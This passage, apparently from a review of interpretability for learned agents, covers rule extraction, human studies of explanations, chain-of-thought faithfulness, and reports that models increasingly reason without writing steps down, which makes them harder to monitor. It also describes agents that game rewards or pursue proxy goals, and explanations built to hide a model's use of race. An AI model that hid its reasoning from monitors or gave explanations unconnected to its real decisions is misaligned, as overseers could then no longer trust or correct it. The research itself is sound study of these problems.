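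The test also changed only the size of the grid. Every grid had one key, one door and one goal, and in the standard version of DoorKey the goal is always in the bottom right corner, so a network that had learned to head for that corner would behave just like one that had learned to head for the goal. Garrido-Merchán's rule "if there is a path to the goal, take a step along it" would fit either network on all three grids.

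### Two goals that fit the same behaviour

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this ambiguity in trained agents. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had required the same moves throughout training, and the agents had learned something closer to the second.

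Suppose someone had extracted rules from such an agent using the training levels, with a vocabulary that included the direction of the coin but not the end of the level. The main rule might have been "move towards the coin". It could have had perfect fidelity and complete coverage on those levels, and it would have looked right to a reader who knew what the reward was for. But it would have mispredicted the agent's behaviour once the coin moved.

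DAgger would not have exposed the mistake, because the student would have played the same levels, with the coin in the same place. A researcher could easily tell the two goals apart by putting the coin behind the character and seeing which way it runs. But someone has to suspect the ambiguity first, and a sensible-looking rule makes that less likely.

The ambiguity also depends on the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. Rules extracted from those levels would also be a better guide, because a rule about the coin and a rule about the end of the level would sometimes predict different moves.

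### What a proof covers

Tests can examine only the situations that someone thinks to try. A formal proof can cover every state in a given range, including states that no agent has visited. Bastani and colleagues checked their tree for simplified Pong as follows:

1. They described the game with five numbers: the ball's position and velocity (two numbers each) and the paddle's position. In this simple version, straight-line equations give the exact motion.
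2. They combined these equations with the tree's decisions, so that each state determined the next one, for up to 40 steps.
3. They had a solver called Z3 search for any starting state in the top half of the screen from which the ball would fail to come back up within 40 steps.
4. If no such state existed, the ball would always return to the top half. The same argument would then apply again from there, so the tree could never lose.

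This search found the losing case described earlier. Bastani and colleagues traced it to a region where the tree took a clearly poor action, and they added a comparison at the top of the tree to select a safer one there. Lengthening the paddle slightly also solved the problem. After each fix, they reran the check and proved that no losing case remained. Each check took under five seconds.

The proof applies to the repaired tree in a game with no friction, perfect bounces and a minimum vertical speed for the ball. Bastani and colleagues could not prove the same for the full Atari game because they had no equations for its motion. For cart-pole, they proved that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified equations of motion. They separately proved that the pole will settle upright if all four state numbers start within 0.03 of zero.

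These guarantees are narrow, but their limits are explicit, unlike the limits of the expert systems that Bobrow and colleagues described. An engineer can compare the proof's assumptions with the real machine to see where the proof no longer applies.

None of these guarantees applies to the original network. They would apply if the tree and the network chose the same action in every relevant state, but proving that would require analysing the network itself, and Bastani and colleagues used trees because that is difficult. A proof also establishes only the property that someone wrote down. For example, engineers might have been satisfied with a proof that a CoinRun agent always reached the end of the level, even though the agent was supposed to collect the coin.

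### When the network or its surroundings change

Rules that were complete and correct on the day of extraction can still go out of date. Bobrow and colleagues describe a program, built at Xerox, for diagnosing faults in a disk drive. The team worked on a prototype for three months, then paused for another three. By the time they returned, the company had replaced the troublesome drive with one that had a single, easily swapped circuit board. The rules were no less accurate about the old drive, but hardly anyone needed them. (New types of computer also accounted for about 35 per cent of the 2,500 rules that Digital had added to XCON by then.)

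Unlike a change in a network's surroundings, retraining can change the action the network chooses in a given state, so an extracted rule that used to match the network may no longer do so. Engineers can detect this by running the retrained network on a stored set of states and counting how often its actions differ from the rules.

That test would miss a change in the environment. Suppose a cart's motor wears out and its pushes become weaker. If nobody retrains the network, it still chooses the same action in every state, so the rules match it as well as before. But the pole now leans further, and the agent reaches states where no evidence supports the rules. To detect this, engineers would have to check which states the agent visits and how often it reaches a default clause or a blind spot.

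Researchers have rarely measured how quickly extracted rules lose fidelity. *When Experience Helps or Hinders* (2026) studies a related problem in a robot experiment that starts two branches from the same saved policy. In one branch, the robot's turning becomes less effective from round 16, without warning, so the first policy it uses after the change still reflects the old conditions. The robot revises its policy after each round, but rules extracted before round 16 would stay the same until someone repeated the extraction.

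Noticing a change may be easier than deciding what to do about it. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a program that had to detect a permanent change in how a system responded to its controls, then decide how to treat data recorded earlier. The program detected the change one episode later in all five runs, but chose the better strategy in only three. In one of the other two, it estimated that a record's age predicted whether the record was out of date no better than chance. The experiment concerned stored data, but people who maintain rules face a similar choice about which ones to keep.

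Regularly repeating the extraction does not always show whether rules are out of date. When rules steered the training in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, the program rebuilt each agent's rules every 50 episodes. Over six rebuilds for each of eight agents, it never withdrew a rule or changed the action a rule required. The program kept all its earlier counts, and the rules prevented the agents from taking actions that would have counted as evidence against those rules. On average, 68 per cent of the observations behind the final rules came from steps on which a rule had forced the action. To check whether a rule still describes a network, researchers need recent runs in which the rule did not restrict the network's actions.

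*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) uses rules about the agent's environment, which describe what happens when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state. After every step, the program compares the outcome with its existing rules and adjusts them if necessary. People could check rules about an agent's behaviour in a similar way, by recording whether the rules predicted each action the network took. A fall in the share of correct predictions would be a sign that the rules were becoming outdated, at least in the states the agent was visiting.

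### Exceptions as a repair

When a check finds a disagreement, maintainers could use the method of ripple-down rules, attaching an exception to the old rule and storing the state that prompted it. Bastani and colleagues added an exception of this kind, a comparison at the top of their Pong tree, although they did so to correct the tree's play rather than to match the network.

The method should work better for networks than it did for human experts in one respect. An expert who added an exception for short-legged toads could not easily tell which frogs it would wrongly cover. Researchers can run the network on thousands of similar states and use the results to set the exception's conditions. They can also rerun the network on all the stored states after each round of retraining.

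Extracting a new set of rules makes more sense than adding exceptions if retraining has changed the network's actions in much of the state space, because the exceptions would soon outnumber the original rules. But small changes in the data can lead a tree-building program to choose a different first comparison, so the new tree may look unfamiliar even if the network's behaviour has barely changed. With exceptions, people have to read only what is new.

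Exceptions can fix only the disagreements that someone has found between the rules and the policy. In CoinRun, the rule "move towards the coin" would have needed no exceptions as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level.

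## Do people judge a learned agent better after reading its rules?

People may read an agent's rules to predict its next action, spot a fault, decide whether to rely on it, or repair it. A reader who succeeds at one of these tasks may still fail at another. For example, someone who read the CoinRun rule "move towards the coin" could have predicted every move on the training levels without suspecting that the agent would run past a coin placed elsewhere.

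Researchers have often called rules readable without testing them on readers. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, reviewed ten years of papers on formal specifications, which set out in precise logic what a system must do and when. Of these, 25 claimed that people could interpret such specifications. Three of the 25 cited research on how people understand information, and none tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

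### Predicting an action

The clearest benefit of a readable model is that people can predict what it will do. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight features. Only some participants could see the multipliers. The versions gave the same price for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

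In the first experiment, 998 people used one of these versions and another 252 had no model. The users guessed each of the model's prices before seeing it. People who saw the two-feature model with its amounts came closest. People who saw all eight amounts did worst, even worse than those who saw none.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found a similar benefit for teams of learned agents. In one task, participants saw a map on which the agents had failed to complete a job, read an explanation of the conditions the agents had not met, and then predicted what would happen on a second map. They answered more questions correctly with the new explanations than with simpler ones that described each agent separately. The comparison does not show how well people would have predicted the agents' behavior without any explanation.

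Two other experiments showed participants an extracted decision tree. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) recruited 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* (2026) recruited 50 people. Participants worked out which action the tree would choose in situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recorded their speed and accuracy, and after four trials asked how much they trusted the tree.

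An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action. But the tree scored higher in the game than the network, so the two must have chosen different actions in some situations. A participant could have answered every question correctly without knowing what the network would do. Participants also only had to follow the tree's comparisons to the end of a branch, which they could do without understanding why the action made sense.

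People can also learn to predict an agent by watching it. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots by showing them the routes the robots took. One robot delivered packages and had to choose between crossing mud and taking a longer route. Narayan drew the mud as yellow squares, so participants had to infer from the routes how much the robot avoided it.

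Between examples, one group predicted the robot's route in a new place, and a second group made the same predictions and explained them. A third group saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and corrected it. The three groups did about equally well on a test immediately afterwards and on another a day later. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly overnight, which Narayan took as a sign of better retention, but the differences were not statistically significant and only 30 people returned for the second test.

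Participants who wrote mainly about the robot's penalties and rewards generally predicted its routes better than those who tried to copy earlier examples. Only two people were in the copying group, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests a limit to rules that list actions without the trade-offs behind them. A reader who knows how heavily the robot is penalized for crossing mud can work out a route on a map that no rule covers.

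### Spotting a fault

Siu and colleagues tested whether people could tell a safe set of rules from an unsafe one. Their 62 participants included members of the public and specialists in formal logic. Each person judged 30 sets of rules, called specifications, for a robot playing capture the flag on a small grid. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win. For example, "reach the flag and return home" would be invalid if the robot could satisfy it and still pass too close to an opponent.

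Participants chose among three answers: valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy the specification, or invalid because some plans would lose. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

Most of the errors came from approving specifications that allowed the robot to lose. Participants judged these wrongly more often than not, though they usually recognised valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. The researchers saw a similar bias when they reanalysed an earlier study of people trained in this kind of logic.

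Overall, participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 people most familiar with formal methods were very confident either way, although participants with more familiarity tended to score somewhat higher.

Checking an extracted decision tree may be easier than checking a specification, because a tree chooses one action in each state, while a specification can permit many plans. But the reader still has to consider every situation in which the agent might start. Someone who follows the tree through a few successful runs could make the same mistake as the participants who stopped at one winning plan.

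Seeing how a model works can also distract people from a fault. The apartment model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for an unusual ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price for it was far too high. People who could see the amounts the model added corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result.

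The people who could not see the amounts seem to have assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed that it would give a lower price than it did. They were worse at predicting the model but better at correcting it, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

In the third experiment, about 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. Seeing the amounts no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, the disadvantage returned but largely disappeared among those who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers attribute the disadvantage to the extra numbers drawing attention away from the apartment. If the same happens with extracted rules, people should study the situation and decide what they would do before they look at the rules.

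The researchers had found the fault by reading the model. They could see from the amount for each bathroom which kind of apartment would expose the fault. They were looking for a case where the model would fail, whereas the participants were trying to estimate prices.

Experiments can plant a fault in a learned agent and test whether people find it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a simulated driver that switched from one policy to another after a trigger, such as being in a certain lane near another car. Thirteen people with some knowledge of computing tried to identify the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, which let them search for examples of the agent's behaviour, and five used a comparison system, HIGHLIGHTS, which selected important moments for them. The researchers had chosen the trigger, so they could check the answers, but groups this small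 cannot reliably show which system is better.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a larger randomised trial, in which 37 people received explanations of an agent and 33 did not. Both groups tried to identify what had caused the agent's failures, and the researchers also measured trust and mental effort. The trial could show whether explanations increase trust without improving diagnosis. But participants already knew that something had gone wrong, as Davis did when he used TEIRESIAS, so the trial did not test whether they would notice a fault on their own.

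### Deciding whether to rely on the agent

In the apartment experiments, seeing a simple model's workings did not make people rely on it more. On ordinary apartments, people using the two-feature model with visible amounts gave estimates no closer to their model's prices than people using the hidden eight-feature model. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the model, but this did not affect their estimates.

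The third experiment used a more precise measure called weight of advice:

weight = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the model's price of $1 million, and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway toward the model's price, so the weight is 0.5. The weight again did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. In the first two experiments, people would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's price. Transparency therefore did not help them follow good advice on those apartments or reject bad advice on the odd one.

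Rules that describe a model inaccurately can have a much larger effect on reliance. For *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use to classify defendants as risky or not risky to release on bail. The students agreed most strongly that it should not use race or gender, and they most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two features the students most wanted.

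The model was already a set of if-then rules, so some participants saw the model itself. Others saw one of three sets of rules extracted to describe it. Forty-one of the students took part in this stage, about ten for each version, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown to participants | Fidelity to the model | Participants who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
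| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Extracted rules with race, gender, jail and court record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Extracted rules with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Extracted rules with jail and court record, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The students judged the model sensibly by the rules they saw, and their written reasons depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared. But the rules in the last two rows left out the features they objected to, even though the model used them. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between about 10 per cent and 70 per cent or more is hard to attribute to chance.

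Even 100 per cent fidelity would not have ruled out the problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features that always have the same value. The model outputs yes when the forbidden feature is zero or more, and the explanation predicts yes when the permitted feature is zero or more. They agree in every case, but the explanation omits the only feature the model uses.

They also prove a more general result for features that are closely but not perfectly related. It depends on three quantities:

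- L is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model.
- R is how often the model disagrees with the closest substitute that avoids the forbidden features.
- A is the fidelity lost when an explanation of that substitute also has to avoid those features.

There is then an explanation without the forbidden features that disagrees with the model in at most L + 2R + A of cases. R counts twice because the proof goes from the unrestricted explanation through the model to the substitute, and then back to the model. If L and R are 1 per cent and A is 0.5 per cent, the misleading explanation has a fidelity of at least 96.5 per cent, so an engineer who accepted anything above 95 per cent would accept it.

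Lakkaraju and Bastani built their explanations to mislead, but an extraction program could produce similar ones by accident when two features predict an agent's actions equally well.

Being able to ask for different explanations may help. Six other students could request rules organised around particular features, such as race, and only one of them trusted the model. Six is too few for a firm conclusion, but these students could look for the missing features instead of accepting the rules they were given.

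*xSRL* (2024) tested trust in reinforcement-learning agents with 270 people, in groups of 30. Participants watched a navigation agent succeed normally, fail under attack, and succeed under attack after a safety patch. They then answered questions about the agent with and without the patch. A good explanation should raise trust in the patched agent and lower it in the unpatched one.

### Repairing the agent

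The best case for readable rules comes from the game Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that process the game in stages a person can inspect. One program supplied the positions of the ball and the two paddles, and another calculated relations between them, such as distances. A small network learned to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers used VIPER to copy the network into a decision tree.

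In one position, the tree chose its action by comparing the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so that their heights were more than 99 per cent correlated. An agent could therefore play well by following the opponent's paddle, which might even have been more reliable than following the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

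The tree alone did not prove that the network relied on the paddle, because the features were so closely related that a tree that used the ball might have matched the network almost as well. The researchers therefore tested the agents in a version of Pong where the opponent still played but was invisible. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for the readable agents and for ordinary networks that learned from the screen. Maps of what influenced the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which gave no reason to suspect a problem.

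The researchers fixed the problem simply by removing the opponent from the objects the agent could consider, and the resulting agents played well in both versions of the game. The fix was possible because the agent had a separate, named input for the opponent, whereas an ordinary network that learns from pixels has no single input to remove.

They also changed an agent's behaviour in Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive child. Agents could score more points by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. An extra reward for getting closer to the child led the agent to complete the level. A person watching the game could have noticed this problem, but watching ordinary games of Pong would probably not have revealed the Pong agent's reliance on the paddle.

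The Pong result shows that reading rules can lead people to find and fix a fault that had gone unnoticed in a widely studied game. But the people who found and fixed it had designed the agents and chosen the terms in the rules. They did not test whether others could find the same fault, or would see it as a fault rather than a clever way to play.

### Does a smaller set of rules help?

Researchers who extract rules usually measure readability by size. Ringer and Tokic count a tree's leaves when they prune it. They acknowledge that a larger tree may be easier to read if its terms are clearer, and that only studies with people can show which measures matter.

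In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) judged trees that copied simulated drivers by how many leaves and features the trees had. One of the drivers followed a hand-written tree with 39 leaves and six features. Because the researchers knew this driver's actual rules, they could have tested whether people who read the smaller trees understood those rules. But they measured only how well the trees matched and replaced the driver.

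The experiments with people give little support for using size as a general measure. One of them, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), followed up the capture-the-flag study with 55 people and longer specifications. In the table, nesting means the number of levels in a specification whose conditions contain other conditions.

| Experiment | Size | Task | Effect of size |
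|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 2 or 8 visible features | Predict the model's price | Predictions were better with 2 features |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 2 or 8 features | Correct a bad price | No strong effect |
| Siu and colleagues | 17 to 49 symbols, 2 to 4 levels of nesting | Judge whether the robot will always win | No significant effect |
| Hurley and colleagues | 43 to 97 symbols, 3 to 5 levels of nesting | Judge whether the robot will always win | No significant effect |

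Small size helped people predict a model, which makes sense because they had less to calculate, but it did not clearly help them find faults. Size might still matter over a wider range, since even the longest of these specifications was short compared with a tree of several hundred leaves. Siu and colleagues also saw a slight tendency towards more mistakes on the more complex specifications. There is less evidence about whether size affects reliance. The law students' trust varied with the features named in the rules, but the experiment was not designed to test the effect of the number of rules. None of these experiments had participants repair an agent, so they cannot show whether size matters for that task.

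How readable people find the rules is not a reliable measure either. Siu and colleagues presented their specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format did not significantly affect how often they were right.

The choice of terms in a tree may matter more than the tree's size. The Pong tree had a term for the vertical distance between the paddles, so its fault was visible in a single comparison. A reader could easily have missed the same relation in a tree that tested each paddle's position separately.

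### Trying to defeat the program

In 1993, Clancey proposed that medical students try to defeat MYCIN with new cases, which would make them do more than follow its rules. He thought the exercise would teach them about computer models as well as medicine. He also wanted them to ask "What gets glossed?" of any formal description of disease, because they needed to know where it left out something important.

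A reader of a learned agent's rules could choose a starting situation, predict how the agent would fail there and explain why. Someone could then run the agent to check the prediction. Similarly, a law student who had read rules that don't mention race might change only a defendant's race and see whether the bail model's answer changed. Because these tests run the agent or model itself, they could expose mistakes in the rules as well as in the reader's understanding.

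If a reader failed to defeat the agent, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might be reliable or the reader might not have thought of the right case. Planted faults, like the trigger in the simulated driver, would help distinguish the two.

The study by Hurley and colleagues comes close to testing Clancey's idea. As in the first study, people judged whether a specification would always make a robot win. Some had to support each answer by drawing routes on the grid. They had to draw three routes that satisfied the specification and won to answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost to answer "invalid". In one group, the program also checked whether each route satisfied the specification.

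| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes required, without checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes required, with checking | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although drawing routes took nearly twice as long. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50 per cent accuracy. The figures exclude eight people who gave up on the task.

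This result counts against the idea that any active exercise will improve judgement, but it is not a full test of Clancey's proposal. Participants could reach the answer "valid" by drawing only winning routes, without looking for a way to lose. In the group without checking, people who wrongly approved an invalid specification were especially likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it, so they could apply the rules correctly and still miss a losing route that the rules allowed. The experiment also lasted only one session, while many of the benefits of active learning in education come from courses that last a term or more.

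One participant did approach the task as Clancey had suggested, by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This participant found no way for the robot to be caught, and only then checked whether it could reach the goal in time.

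## Do the lessons hold for agents built on language models?

The people in those experiments mostly read rules as trees, formulas or lists. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more, can turn such rules into ordinary sentences. Language models also act as agents, for instance by writing software or planning a car's path, and many write out their reasoning before they act. Readable explanations are much easier to get than they were for MYCIN's builders, but a fluent explanation may not describe the process that chose the action.

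### Putting a branch into words

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, combined tree extraction with a language model. Their method has three steps:

1. Use DAgger to copy the agent into a decision tree.
2. Follow the tree for the current state and list every condition on that branch.
3. Give a language model the list, the agent's action, a description of the task and three worked examples by a human expert, and ask for a short explanation.

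The main test was a simulated search and rescue in a building with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. In one worked example, the branch has 32 conditions, such as a certain room containing no rubble or the engineer not being in another room. The expert explained that the engineer moved east because there was rubble two rooms away, apparently to clear it. This explanation is far easier to read than the 32 conditions. But the branch also includes a condition about rubble in a room further off, and no condition specifies a destination, so the expert had to infer one.

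Zhang and colleagues tested whether such inferences were right by using agents that followed hand-written programs. One kind of agent explored every room before doing anything else, another cleared rubble and rescued victims as it found them, and a third followed a fixed route and ignored both rubble and victims. The table shows how often explanations by the language model GPT-4 named the right strategy. The first two columns cover only situations in which exploring and rescuing agents would make the same move, and each figure in them is based on 20 explanations.

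| What GPT-4 received | Rescuing agent | Exploring agent | Fixed-route agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tree's branch | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| Only the current state and action | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Without the branch, GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent on a rescue mission was trying to rescue people. Its explanations were often right when the agent was doing so and almost never right when it wasn't. Like Wick and Thompson's reconstructive explanations, they gave a sensible reason for the move, but not necessarily the agent's actual reason.

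The branch corrected most of these mistakes but left some details wrong. For the exploring agent, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 90 per cent of the cases in the table but the right destination in only 35 per cent. The branch also made GPT-4 much less likely to invent facts. GPT-4 sometimes invented more when given recorded states and actions than when given no extra information, possibly because it was more cautious when it had less to go on.

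### Readers and invented content

Zhang and colleagues then showed explanations to 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Their predictions were significantly more accurate after reading GPT-4's account of the branch than with no explanation. They were also more accurate with GPT-4's account than with a plain list of the branch's conditions, the closest equivalent here to MYCIN's English translation of a rule. This fits the older finding that an accurate trace can be a poor explanation.

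But the prose helped partly because it stated a purpose, and that purpose was GPT-4's guess. Swartout had expected the same difficulty with computer code, because the same steps can serve different purposes.

Participants also marked any statements they thought were false. Their marks were not significantly related to where the invented content was, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that people cannot reliably detect it. The study was too small to settle this, because its estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a considerable ability to spot invented content or none. Still, the result gives developers good reason not to rely on readers to catch such errors.

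People's preferences were also a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. They did not significantly prefer explanations based on the branch to those based on recorded states and actions, although the branch explanations led to better predictions. In interviews, some said they noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent. Users of expert systems had shown a similar gap between satisfaction and correct decisions.

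This method can go wrong if the tree differs from the agent or if the language model adds something that is not in the branch. In the tests, the trees chose the agent's action 75 to 100 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues gave an explanation only when the tree and agent chose the same action. The exploring engineer's tree was right 83 per cent of the time, so about one in six of the engineer's actions would get no explanation. A supervisor may most want to understand these actions, because the tree failed to predict them. Even when the tree and agent choose the same action, they may reach it in different ways.

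Printing the branch next to the prose would let a careful reader catch some of the language model's additions, but it would not reveal a fault in the tree. MYCIN avoided both problems by using fixed templates to translate the rules it ran, but its explanations often left out the purpose.

### The agent's own written reasoning

An agent built on a language model may still need a tree, even though many such models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Like a rule trace, a chain of thought is in order, readable and specific to the case. But MYCIN's history tree recorded rules as the interpreter applied them, whereas a chain of thought is text that the model produces. The action may depend on that text, or on calculations inside the network that the text leaves out.

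Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied this in models that plan a car's path from camera images. Their model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names a decision such as "keep lane", and then outputs the path as a series of points. They checked five pairs for consistency:

- the image and the description
- the description and the justification
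- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

Their strict definition of faithfulness requires the action to depend on the reasoning, which is different from passing all five checks. If a researcher replaced "keep lane" with "turn right" in the reasoning, the model would have to plan a right turn to count as faithful, even if the image suggested going straight.

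They prove that a model that is faithful in this sense would pass all five checks if the judge made no mistakes, because each stage would be produced from the one before and its content could be traced back. A failed check is therefore evidence that the text did not produce the action in the way it appears to. But passing all five checks does not prove that a model is faithful, since it could choose its path directly from the image and separately write a justification that happens to fit.

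Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane. The model writes that the next lane is clear and that it will change lanes, then plans the change. All five checks would pass. If the model still planned the same change with the tree removed from the image, the tree could not have been the reason.

Many models fail even the weaker test. Foutter and colleagues trained several versions of a planner and tried them on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. The first version learned only from human driving with written reasoning attached, and the others were trained further with reinforcement learning.

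| What the further training rewarded | Average error of the path (lower is better) | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| An accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| An accurate path and consistent reasoning | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Rewarding consistency raised the pass rate considerably and made the paths only slightly less accurate. Some of the gain may come from learning what the judge accepts, because the judge, another language model called Gemini, had also labelled the examples used to train the program that gave the reward. However, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check.

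Using a check as a training target has a more basic problem. Training can make the text match the action without making the action depend on the text, so passing the check becomes weaker evidence of where the action came from.

Changing the scene is a better test of dependence. Foutter and colleagues edited 66 images to add a sudden hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. In one of these scenes, a model rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for the cyclist, then planned to speed up. Based on the percentages for the planner trained for consistency, its path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes and its reasoning in 12, but the two responded together in only five. For the other models, they did so in about three. Foutter and colleagues describe the planner's result as a 1.6-fold improvement over the strongest of the others, but the difference is only about two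 scenes.

MYCIN's trace often lacked reasons. A language model's chain of thought has roughly the opposite weakness, because it gives many reasons that may not have produced the model's action. In that respect it is more like an expert's account of a decision, and since it comes before the answer, it most resembles the thinking aloud that Ericsson and Simon trusted. But a researcher can delete or rewrite a model's reasoning, rerun the model and see whether the action changes, which nobody could do with a physician's thoughts.

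Readers also need to check what a study means by "faithful". *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls a reasoning step faithful if the evidence supplied with the question supports it. A model could do very well by that standard even if it didn't reach its answer through the steps it gave.

### How informative is written reasoning now?

Written reasoning is most likely to be informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. The written steps must then include some of the working, just as they must for a person who needs paper to do long division. If the model can solve the problem without them, the text may have little to do with the answer.

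In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with endorsers from several AI companies, recommended monitoring models' written reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warned that developers' decisions could make this monitoring less useful. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their written reasoning contained. OpenAI found this reassuring because text that a model cannot easily shape is more likely to reveal what the model is doing.

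The evidence from late 2026 is less encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's announcement, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who wrote it, had expected.

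One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. GPT-6 Astra's written steps may be optional for problems up to the 40-minute level.

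OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could also do more reasoning without writing it down. Some design changes also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that more capable models will be harder to monitor through what they write.

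The text can still be useful, but evidence that one model's reasoning is informative may not apply to the next. A change to MYCIN's interpreter could also make some of the system's explanations wrong, but a programmer could read the new code to see what had changed. Researchers have to test a new language model to find out how informative its reasoning still is. People can also examine what an agent does, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes actions and outputs among the evidence a monitor can use.

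### Rules inferred from choices

A third approach ignores what a model writes about its reasons and infers rules from its choices, as Michalski and Chilausky did with diagnosed soybean plants. Developers often train and test language models on pairs of answers, with a record of which answer a person or another model preferred. Constitutional AI, a training method, begins with a written list of principles, called a constitution, and has a model use it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the preferences to a constitution:

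1. Show a language model each pair and the preferred answer, and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Group similar principles together.
3. Keep one principle from each group.
4. Have a language model apply each principle to the pairs, and count how often it picks the preferred answer.
5. Keep the principles that help most, and drop any that rarely apply.

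They score the finished list by giving it to a language model and measuring how often the model makes the original choice. This is a form of fidelity in which a language model applies the rules.

In one test, Findeis and colleagues created choices from known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The method often recovered principles close to the originals. In another test, they took people's preferences between answers and reversed them all. GPT-4o matched 27 per cent of the reversed choices on its own and 66 per cent with a constitution inferred from 65 other pairs, so the constitution clearly contained some information about the reversed preferences.

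The original, unreversed preferences were harder to learn from. GPT-4o's choices already matched most of them, and it did about as well without a constitution as with one. A high score on such data therefore doesn't show that the principles explain the choices, because the model might make the same choices without them.

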